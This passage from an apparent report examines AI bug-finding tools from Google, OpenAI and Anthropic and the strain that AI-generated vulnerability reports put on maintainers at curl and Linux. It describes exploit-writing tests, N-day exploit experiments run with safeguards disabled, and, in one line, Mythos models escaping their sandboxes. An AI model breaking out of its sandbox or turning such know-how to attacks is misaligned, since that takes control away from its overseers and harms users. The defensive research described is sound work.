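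Google's threat analysts did an important part of the work. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify it. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, said that a human doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. As in variant analysis, the agent had a starting point, which this time came from watching attackers.

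SQLite's developers describe the flaw in much milder terms. They write in their list of CVEs that someone who can already inject database commands into an application might cause "a read off the end of an array", and they don't mention an attack. They introduce the list with a warning that most CVEs about SQLite are not true vulnerabilities, since an attacker who can run any database command has usually broken into the application by another route.

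Google published its technical advisory in late August. *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a message to a security mailing list, includes it alongside SQLite's entry. According to the advisory, the flaw occurs when a query refers to more than 32,767 columns while computing a sum or similar total. SQLite stored the column's position in a 16-bit number that couldn't hold a larger value, so the position became negative. The program then read from and wrote to the wrong place in memory. Google rated the severity high and said the flaw could let an attacker run code remotely.

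| | Google | SQLite's developers |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Read and write outside an array | Read past the end of an array |
| Consequence | Possible remote code execution | None stated |
| Date of fix | 30 June 2025, two days after the report | 27 June 2025 |
| Planned attack | Yes, imminent | Not mentioned |

Google's description of the memory error is more convincing than SQLite's because Google names the function in which the write happens, while SQLite's entry is a one-sentence summary. In both accounts, the attacker needs control over the query. SQLite's developers are therefore probably right that most applications were never in danger, even if the flaw was serious for the few that let strangers run queries. Google dates the fix two days after the release that contained it.

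INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw's severity at 7.2 ("high") under the newest version of the scoring system and 9.8 ("critical") under the older one. Google is the only source for its claim about the planned attack, and it declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues had been. The CVE record in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) listed exploitation as "none" on the day of Google's announcement, which is consistent with either an attack stopped in time or one that was never imminent.

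The same SQLite list includes six CVEs from 2026 for flaws that nobody could reproduce and that the developers think are AI hallucinations. SQLite's developers don't issue CVEs themselves and often learn of them weeks after a bug is fixed, so they can do little beyond adding corrections.

Google then ran Big Sleep on a larger scale and in August 2025 announced 20 new vulnerabilities in open source software, including the media toolkit FFmpeg and the image converter ImageMagick, as Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported. Others were in the Redis database and in software for printing and for processing XML, a common document format. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the agent found and reproduced all of them without human intervention, and their possible impact ranged from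 low to high. None had a fix yet, so Google withheld the details, and nobody outside Google and the affected projects could judge how serious the flaws were.

### How CodeMender makes and checks a patch

CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, also writes the fix. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses a debugger and a code browser much as Big Sleep does, but to find the cause of a known flaw. The cause can be far from the crash. In one example, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements.

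For count_event, the obvious patch replaces `n == -2` with `n < 0`, so that the function ignores floating events as well as unknown ones. CodeMender can check such a patch by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, which should differ only for floating events. It can also fuzz the patched version to look for new crashes. It can use a solver, a program that works out mathematically whether any value meets a set of conditions, to check whether n can still be negative on the last line. A second language model compares the two versions for unintended changes. If any check fails, the agent revises the patch and tries again.

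A patch could pass all these checks and still be wrong. For example, Calread may have been meant to count floating events under an eighth heading, which only Ines and her colleague would know. In 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, and the project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it.

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a flaw in it. Google used it on libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a buffer overflow to break into iPhones in 2023. The agent added annotations giving the size of each buffer, which the compiler uses to insert a check before each access. Popa and Flynn say this would have made the 2023 flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. The approach is attractive for an overloaded project because one round of review can deal with many future reports.

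In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that open source projects accepted, some of them in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. Google did not say how many patches the projects had turned down, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

A patch would have saved Ines only part of her weekend. CodeMender could also have helped with the test, but her colleague would still have had to review the change, and the two of them would have had to publish it.

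### Both systems in 2026

Google began offering CodeMender to business customers as a preview in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, say that CodeMender now builds a working attack for each suspected flaw and runs that attack in an isolated environment, which provides a form of proof beyond the crash. It can also take in findings from other scanners, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, so a team could use it only to check and fix those findings. The customer's developers approve each patch. The latest public total of fixes accepted by open source projects is still the 72 from October 2025, as the announcement gave no newer count.

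On 5 November, when the product was still in preview, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that Google had added stronger isolation and human checks before the agent writes files or runs commands. Customers can now limit a scan to files changed since the last one, which lowers the cost. An executive at the defence company Thales said early tests showed the product could cut the time needed to find vulnerabilities by more than 95%, with people still in charge of validating and fixing them.

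The best figures on the systems' regular use come from Chrome. Big Sleep and CodeMender check all new changes to the browser's code every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. A flaw caught at this stage needs no advisory or emergency release, and attackers never get a chance to use it.

According to the same post, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek put the total for 2026 at more than 1,800 by late July. Most of the credit goes to a Gemini-based system, separate from Big Sleep, that the Chrome team built early in the year. One of the bugs it found had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let a hijacked web page process read files on the user's computer.

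Language models now draft fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, and other agents criticise the drafts and write tests before a developer looks at them. Google can include more than a thousand fixes in two versions of Chrome because it pays the reviewers and controls the release schedule. When Big Sleep finds flaws in other people's software, the projects' own maintainers have to do that work, and FFmpeg's developers have publicly quarrelled with Google over this.

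## The OpenAI and Anthropic tools and the case that AI bug-finding helps defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both contributed to the March grant, also sell agents that find vulnerabilities and propose fixes. Like Google, they have used these agents on open source projects that other people maintain. Both companies defend this by arguing that attackers will soon search the same code with similar models, so defenders should search it first.

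### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025 as a private test for selected partners. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent built on GPT-5 that works in four stages.

Aardvark starts by reading a project's whole repository, which contains its code and past changes. From this it writes a threat model, a description of what the software should protect and where an attack could come from. For Calread, the threat model would list calendar files as a possible source of attack because they come from strangers. The mistake in count_event matters for security because a stranger chooses the name of the day. In a program that reads only its owner's settings file, the same mistake might be a bug with no effect on security.

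The agent then checks each new commit (a recorded change to the code) against the threat model and the rest of the repository, because a commit that looks harmless on its own can cause a flaw elsewhere. If a Calread developer changed day_number to return −1 for floating events, the new lines would be fine, but count_event, perhaps in another file, would start writing to memory before the start of its array. When a customer first connects a repository, Aardvark also searches the project's history for older flaws.

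Next, Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no harm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then writes a patch. Aardvark scans the patch and attaches it to the finding for a person to review. Unlike many older tools, Aardvark doesn't rely on fuzzing.

In tests on repositories with known or planted flaws, Aardvark found 92% of them. This figure, called recall, doesn't account for false findings, so a scanner that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%. In real open source projects, Aardvark's findings had led to ten CVEs.

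On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and began opening it to paying ChatGPT customers. Users can edit the threat model, and the agent adjusts that model when they correct a finding's severity. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, false positive rates fell by more than half during the private test, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. If the false positive rate started at 80%, halving it would still leave 40%, and triaging those false findings would waste a lot of time.

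In the 30 days before the launch, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114. OpenAI did not say how many of these findings customers had confirmed or fixed.

The count had risen to fourteen CVEs from open source projects, including two that someone else had reported too. (OpenAI's list of examples has sixteen CVE numbers, so OpenAI may have counted those two separately.) Several of the flaws would never crash a program. One let an attacker bypass two-factor login in Gogs, a program for hosting code, and another left a login session unchanged after the user changed the password.

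OpenAI also said maintainers had told it that they got plenty of vulnerability reports, but that too many were poor. It said it would therefore send them only findings it was highly confident in.

### Claude Code's reviews and the 500 flaws

Anthropic began with tools for checking new code. In August 2025 it gave Claude Code, its programming agent, a command that scans a developer's work for common flaws such as faulty login checks. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) also introduced a GitHub add-on that reviews each new pull request and comments on lines that look dangerous.

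Anthropic then searched other people's code. In work published in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with current versions of open source projects, debuggers and fuzzers. They didn't tell it how to use the tools or add a special framework like Google's Naptime. The model found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them decades old.

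The team concentrated on memory errors because a crash or a warning from AddressSanitizer confirms them. Claude removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's researchers then checked each flaw in the first batch and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew. This is much more work than the senders of fabricated reports do, and it moves part of the triage from the maintainer to the finder.

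One of the flaws was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The GIF format uses a compression method called LZW, which builds a table of earlier sequences and replaces repeats with short codes. CGIF's developers had assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But the table has a fixed size, and when it fills up, LZW adds a special "clear" code to the output, which can make the output larger than the input. Claude used this to build an image that grew when compressed, and CGIF wrote past the end of its buffer. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF without finding the flaw, because it appears only when the lines run in a very particular order.

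Anthropic next tried Firefox, which is harder because Mozilla and others have tested it heavily. Claude took twenty minutes to find a first flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Three people at Anthropic checked it and sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. Meanwhile, Claude found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, even if it hadn't checked each one.

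The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities found over two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's paid engineers could take in 112 reports at once, but that many would have swamped Ines and her colleague.

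Mozilla's engineers said they trusted Anthropic's reports because of their small test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed patches. Mozilla could run the test cases and see Firefox fail. The HTTP/3 report to curl had also come with plenty of code, but none of it produced the claimed crash.

The team also asked Claude to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version of the browser with some defences removed. The attempts cost about $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. They doubted that the gap would last long. A month later, Anthropic announced a model that closed most of it.

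### Claude Security and its method of checking

Anthropic launched Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026, bringing this kind of search to business customers. Open source maintainers could apply for free access. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) explains that the tool, unlike a rule-based scanner, traces how data moves through a program. Claude then rechecks each finding by trying to prove or disprove it. Findings that pass this check get a severity rating and a confidence rating, and a developer has to approve every patch.

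A second check by the same model is weaker evidence of a bug than a crash. When the reported flaw is in a program's logic, one run of Claude checks an argument from another run, and both may make the same mistake about the code. Anthropic gave no error rate at the launch.

The company later shortened the tool's name to Claude Security and on 30 April opened the tool to all enterprise customers. By then, hundreds of organisations had tried it, and several teams had gone from a scan to an applied patch in one sitting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that it gained recurring scans and automatic tracking of fixes in October.

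### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and chose not to release it to the public. Roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. Claude rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of Claude then work in parallel on different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a working demonstration. Another copy reads the bug reports and rejects those describing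 real but trivial bugs.

Professional reviewers check the most severe findings before Anthropic contacts a maintainer. Of the first 198 reports they reviewed, their severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89%. Accurate ratings help a maintainer with forty open reports decide which to read first.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Mythos Preview was also much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws. It wrote 181 working exploits in the Firefox test, where Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. Anthropic said this ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, not from training the model specifically for it.

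Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, confirmed the jump in exploitation ability. On an index of about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing and Daybreak, an OpenAI initiative, had also brought a surge of spending on searches, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. A scan of curl, whose developers had already used several AI tools, found only one low-severity vulnerability. Models had already improved a great deal before Mythos. The best results on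 CyberGym, a test based on past vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 with a modest further gain, and Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, that blocks security work attackers could also use. Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's security tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its sandbox (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

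### Whether hidden flaws would stay hidden

When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, it wrote that attackers will use AI to find weaknesses faster than ever, but that defenders who move quickly can find and patch the same weaknesses. OpenAI likewise said it was working to tip the balance "in favor of defenders". Both companies profit if people accept this argument, so its premises need checking. It assumes that the flaws already exist, that attackers will have similar models, and that maintainers can act on a finding before attackers do, and it concludes that searching early makes users safer.

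The claim that the flaws already exist is hard to dispute. Searches find old mistakes, such as the one in OpenBSD. Developers also keep adding new ones, and OpenAI's testing suggested that about 1.2% of commits introduce a bug.

But a flaw that nobody knows about does no harm. If attackers would never have discovered it, finding it only makes work for maintainers and creates a risk that the details could leak. A flaw's age also does not prove that it is dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed, but Anthropic thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack, so fixing it may have made very few people safer.

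Defenders can reply that separate searches find the same flaws. Someone else also reported two of OpenAI's fourteen CVEs, and Google said attackers already knew of the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep identified in 2025. Fourteen is a small sample, and if that rate were typical, six out of seven early fixes would give no protection against the other searcher, who would not have found those flaws. But the overlap should grow as more people search the same projects with similar models. A flaw that one person with a debugger was unlikely to find in 2020 is much more likely to be found when thousands of people can have an agent read the whole program.

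### Whether attackers will have similar models

There is fairly strong evidence that attackers will get such models. GPT-5.5 wasn't far behind Mythos Preview, and other companies are building models too. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a blog post about Anthropic's work with Opus 4.6, argues that preventing misuse is "probably impossible", because people blocked by one company can go to another.

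According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small models with downloadable weights can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. No company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is limited evidence of what attackers can do.

A more awkward objection is that the companies warning about such models also build them. If AI laboratories stopped improving their models' security skills, defenders would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic replies that the skill comes with general progress in coding, so a company can't easily leave it out but can control who uses it first. It says Project Glasswing gives defenders a "window of time" before others have similar models.

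Epoch AI's index allows a rough estimate of that window. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an ordinary leading model would reach its April 2026 level around November, though Epoch AI's range runs from 3 to 13 months. The estimate mostly concerns exploitation. The head start in finding flaws was probably shorter, because older models were already good at that.

Since August, Anthropic has also tried to widen defenders' access by sharing Mythos 5's results without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested patches, but can't ask it to write an exploit. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a dishonest reader can also learn from a finding where to attack, and a company's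 code usually includes open source libraries that many others use.

Anthropic has since loosened its limits on finding flaws. It says Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. The restrictions now apply more to exploiting flaws than to finding them. That seems sensible if defenders need to find flaws and seldom need to attack anyone, though they sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

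### Whether maintainers can act first

Defenders who learn of a flaw before attackers do still have to fix it before attackers exploit it. SQLite's developers fixed the first flaw Big Sleep found on the day they received the report, and Claude Security customers can fix flaws in their own code without waiting for anyone else's approval.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it, so the advantage can disappear when the finder and the fixer are different people. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company.

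They may even be slightly worse off, because more people now know about the flaw, and coordinated disclosure usually ends in publication whether or not a fix is ready. The maintainer may also have spent the weekend on a harmless AI finding instead of a dangerous flaw that a person found and reported.

Both companies have responded by changing how they report flaws. Anthropic has people check its reports and prioritizes the most severe. OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy without rigid deadlines, which helps Ines but also gives an attacker more time to find the same flaw. When Carlini and colleagues published the Opus 4.6 results, they had the opposite worry, that the usual 90-day deadline might not work given the speed and number of AI discoveries.

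In October 2026 Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that scans only the projects that sign up for it, so maintainers can decide whether they have time for more findings. But they are still responsible for verifying the reports and fixes, according to *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### What a published fix gives away

Publishing a fix for open source software also gives attackers an opportunity, because they can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then exploit it against users who haven't installed the fix. Security researchers call a publicly known flaw an N-day, in contrast to a zero-day, which the maintainers don't yet know about. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited.

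Anthropic tested how much its models speed this up. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave the models the changed lines from 18 Firefox security patches, without Mozilla's tests, and copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after each fix. A crash or exploit counted only if it worked on the old copy and failed on the new one. They ran a similar test on 21 patches to the core of Windows, but there the models had only the compiled program. The team turned off the safeguards on its public models, such as Opus 4.8.

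| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox patches that led to a crash (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox patches that led to a working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows patches that led to a crash (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows patches that led to full control | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla released the corrected browser 18 days after the fix appeared in its public code. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of them.

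These were not complete attacks, since the Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine, outside the browser and its other defences, and a real attacker also has to reach victims and avoid detection. Even so, the study is strong evidence that users can no longer count on having weeks to update safely after a fix is published. The danger would last longer at Calread than at Mozilla, because three mail programs have to adopt the new version before their users can install it.

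People can also use a fix to find similar flaws, through the same variant analysis that Google used with Big Sleep. Opus 4.6 did this with GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. After fuzzing and then reading the code both failed, it looked through the project's history and found an old commit that had fixed a security problem. It checked where else the program called the same function, found a place that the developers had not fixed, and built a file that made GhostScript crash. An attacker could have done the same, so a batch of a thousand AI-assisted fixes may give attackers many good places to look for similar flaws.

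Defenders can look for the variants before attackers do, since keeping fixes secret is not workable for open source. Before publishing a patch, a maintainer could ask a model where else the same mistake occurs and fix every case in one release. Projects can also publish releases sooner. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to rewrite critical parts in languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors and so leave fewer flaws to patch.

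None of this helps much with a hospital device that its owner can update only twice a year. A public fix may put such a device in more danger for months, though leaving the flaw unfixed would also be risky.

### When an early search makes users safer

Mass searching could also prompt attackers to use the flaws they hold in secret at once, before defenders find and fix them. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days in the near future?*, a forum post written after the Mythos announcement, raises this possibility but notes that AI may not find the flaws attackers value most, and that holders may still prefer to wait for an important target. The worry is plausible, but there is no evidence for it so far.

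Anthropic's own researchers expect AI to help defenders in the long run, but they admit that attackers could have the advantage for a time if laboratories release models carelessly. In their report on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, which helped attackers, as people had feared, but later became a normal part of defence.

The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but incomplete. A fuzzer produces a crash, which an expert then has to turn into an attack, and that can take weeks. Mythos Preview can do both, so defenders have less time to respond than they had when fuzzers were new. But the newer tools also propose patches, which fuzzers didn't.

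The defenders' argument is strongest for code that nobody is using yet. When Claude Code finds a flaw in a pull request, or Codex Security finds one in a commit before the next release, the developer can fix it while they still remember the change. As with Google's daily checks of Chrome, the flaw never reaches users. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expects AI-written software to increase demand for automatic scanning beyond what manual reviews can meet.

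Searching early for bugs in code that people already use can still help, but only after somebody has written a fix, released it and persuaded users to install it. Mozilla can do all three because its browser updates itself. A volunteer whose library is built into other people's products controls only the first two steps, and may not have time for them.

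## The view that finding flaws has outrun fixing them

In 2025 fabricated reports were a minor nuisance for the Linux kernel's security team. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who warned in the grant announcement that money alone would not solve the problem, was seeing about one a week, which he called "not bad overall" in *Quote of the week* (2025). By the spring of 2026, he was telling an interviewer that "the world switched" about a month earlier, and that all open source projects were now getting AI-made reports that were good and real (excerpted in Willison, 2026).

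Willison posted the excerpt on 3 April, but Kroah-Hartman had linked to the interview on 26 March, in a discussion that hanno (2026) started about AI and vulnerabilities. The switch he described therefore came in late February. The Linux Foundation announced its grant on 17 March, during this change, when the press was still writing mostly about slop.

The change was probably more gradual than Kroah-Hartman suggested. In the same discussion, a developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers, said the quality of reports had risen sharply late in 2025. Stenberg thinks the change reached curl in March. hanno, who admits to a bias towards stories about AI failing, had at first attributed the Firefox results to money, since a rich company with a top security team could find plenty of bugs in Firefox anyway. But similar reports kept appearing everywhere, and hanno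 no longer had any reason to doubt them.

According to the third view of the overload, accurate reports can burden maintainers more than false ones, because a maintainer can close a false report and move on but has to fix the flaw that a true one describes.

### The hours behind a true report

A short formula gives the hours that a batch of reports takes:

hours = N × (a + p × f)

Maintainers receive N reports, and each takes time a to assess. A share p of the reports are valid, and each of those takes a further time f to fix, including the test, review, advisory and release.

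In a hypothetical project, assessing a report takes 4 hours and fixing a flaw takes 20. In a month with 10 reports, 5% of them valid, the maintainers need 10 × (4 + 0.05 × 20) = 50 hours. A year later they get 20 reports a month and 16% are valid, so they need 20 × (4 + 0.16 × 20) = 144 hours. The 5% and 16% are close to curl's confirmation rates in 2025 and spring 2026.

| Hours per month | 10 reports, 5% valid | 20 reports, 16% valid |
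|---|---|---|
| Assessing false reports | 38 | 67 |
| Assessing valid reports | 2 | 13 |
| Fixing valid flaws | 10 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 144 |

In the second case, false reports take up under half of the maintainers' time instead of three quarters, and the project fixes about three flaws a month instead of one every two months. But the total workload has almost tripled. Removing every false report before anyone read it would still leave 77 hours of work, more than the whole load in the month when nearly every report was false.

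Most of the increase comes from the number of reports. Ten reports at 16% would take 72 hours, so the higher quality adds 22 hours and the doubling adds another 72. Someone who blames fabrication could fairly answer that volume is still the main problem. But volume and quality are hard to separate, since people probably send more reports when their tools find more flaws.

The formula also oversimplifies by treating a as fixed. A true report with a working reproducer can take less time to assess than a polished fake, as Mozilla found with Anthropic's test cases. That saving shrinks the gap between the two totals but doesn't reduce the 64 hours of fixing.

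If the maintainers can spare 60 hours a month, they can handle the first load with time left over. Under the second load, even if they do nothing wrong, they fall 84 hours further behind every month and have a backlog of about a thousand hours after a year.

### Curl in May 2026

Curl came close to this in May 2026. On Thursday 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, the project received 18 security reports within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* wrote that two years earlier, that many would have taken two months to arrive. His team assessed most of the reports over the following days, because nobody knew when another day like it would come.

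In *The pressure*, a blog post from the same month, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving more than once a day, at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. They were long, detailed and far better than before. Halfway through the release cycle, curl already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a CVE announcement, a record for the project. He expected curl to pass thirty published CVEs for 2026 before the middle of the year.

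He spent almost all his working days on the reports, from checking the claims to writing the patches and advisories. He normally works about 50 hours a week and was now working more. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to work less.

With seven reports a week, 16% of them valid, Stenberg's earlier estimate of 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report and the invented 20 hours per fix, the formula gives a rough workload of 33 to 106 hours a week for curl's team. The same calculation for 2024, when curl received 86 reports, gives 8 to 25 hours a week. Curl's real fixing time may be quite different, but it would have to be very short for one full-time developer and a few part-time colleagues to manage the current workload comfortably.

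A good objection to treating this as an emergency is that every curl vulnerability of the last few years has been of low or medium severity. The project last published a high-severity one in October 2023. Stenberg admits that the team could ignore the reports and that the pressure is mostly mental. He and his colleagues feel responsible for software with perhaps thirty billion installations. But they can't know whether a flaw is minor until somebody has assessed the report, so ignoring minor flaws would save only the time spent fixing them.

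Stenberg wanted companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers. He thought it was too late for that to help in the short term, and he didn't expect much to change. In July the project temporarily stopped accepting reports.

Curl is unusual in its fame and its paying customers, but a small project could be in the same difficulty with far fewer reports.

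### Several people, one flaw

Willison (2026) also quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security team. Tarreau said the team's private mailing list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week in 2025, and he attributed the whole increase to AI slop. Since the start of 2026, he said, the list had received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

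Tarreau also saw the same bug reported by two different people every day, which was new. By 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a message that GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026) reproduced. He blamed enormous duplication by people running the same tools on the same code. A duplicate can be entirely accurate and useless only because somebody else sent it first, though the headline of Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* described these reports as junk.

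In the formula, a duplicate adds a but not f, so it takes less work than a new flaw. It can still take a while to recognise, because two people may report different crashes caused by the same mistake. Private reporting makes duplicates more likely, since the second finder can't look up what the first one sent. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* quotes Torvalds in its headline describing the private list as "a waste of time for everybody involved". Secrecy also protects users less when several strangers find the same flaw in the same week with a tool anyone can use, because an attacker could have found it too.

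Many of the correct reports didn't belong on a security list. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a proposed change to the kernel's reporting guide, wrote that people should file most of the tools' findings as regular bugs. The systemd developer complained similarly that language models find real bugs but don't understand a complicated security model well enough to tell whether an attacker could use them. hanno replied that humans have this problem too, and that experts often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reported that the kernel has since changed its guide again.

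Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to understand the bug and write a patch as well. That moves some of the work to the finder, but by late summer the patches had become a burden too. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one part of his work for Linux 7.3 were low-priority fixes and clean-ups that AI had prompted. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* in Tom's Hardware.

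The same article reported that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release had risen from about 500 to more than 1,500 with Linux 7.2. That increase overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of the flaws were in obscure drivers. By this count, the developers were fixing about three times as many flaws as before, but they were still overwhelmed.

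### Anthropic's count of reported and patched flaws

Anthropic publishes detailed figures on what happens to Claude's findings. The latest figures, from 2 November 2026, cover about a year and had not changed nearly three weeks later.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
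| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it, so 37,966 is not a count of real flaws. Each row is also not necessarily a subset of the row above. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported, 1,862 had been reviewed by one of six outside security firms, which judged nearly all the findings they reviewed to be real. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that review, some because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and may include false positives.

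The reports went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. If half the reports need a fix, the invented figures from the earlier example, 4 hours per report and another 20 per fix, come to 105 hours of work per project. A volunteer with three hours a week would need about eight months.

Checking was slow even for Anthropic. About 4,100 of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms had confirmed were still unreported. Some were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Roughly 28,000 other candidates had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It could hire six security firms and still couldn't check findings as fast as its models produced them, so two volunteers have little chance of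 keeping up.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. This is the most striking number in support of the third view, but it doesn't measure the share that they will eventually fix, because patches trail reports. Suppose a company sends out 500 reports a month for ten months, and maintainers fix every flaw exactly six months after receiving the report. At the end of the tenth month they have fixed 2,000 of 5,000, or 40%, although the final rate will be 100%. If the company had sent most of its reports in the last few months, the figure would be much lower. Anthropic's total includes findings it recorded as late as 31 October, two days before the count.

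Some reported flaws will never get a patch because the report was wrong, the maintainer already knew about the flaw, or the affected code is hardly reachable. A better measure would be to track all the reports from one month until maintainers had fixed or rejected each one.

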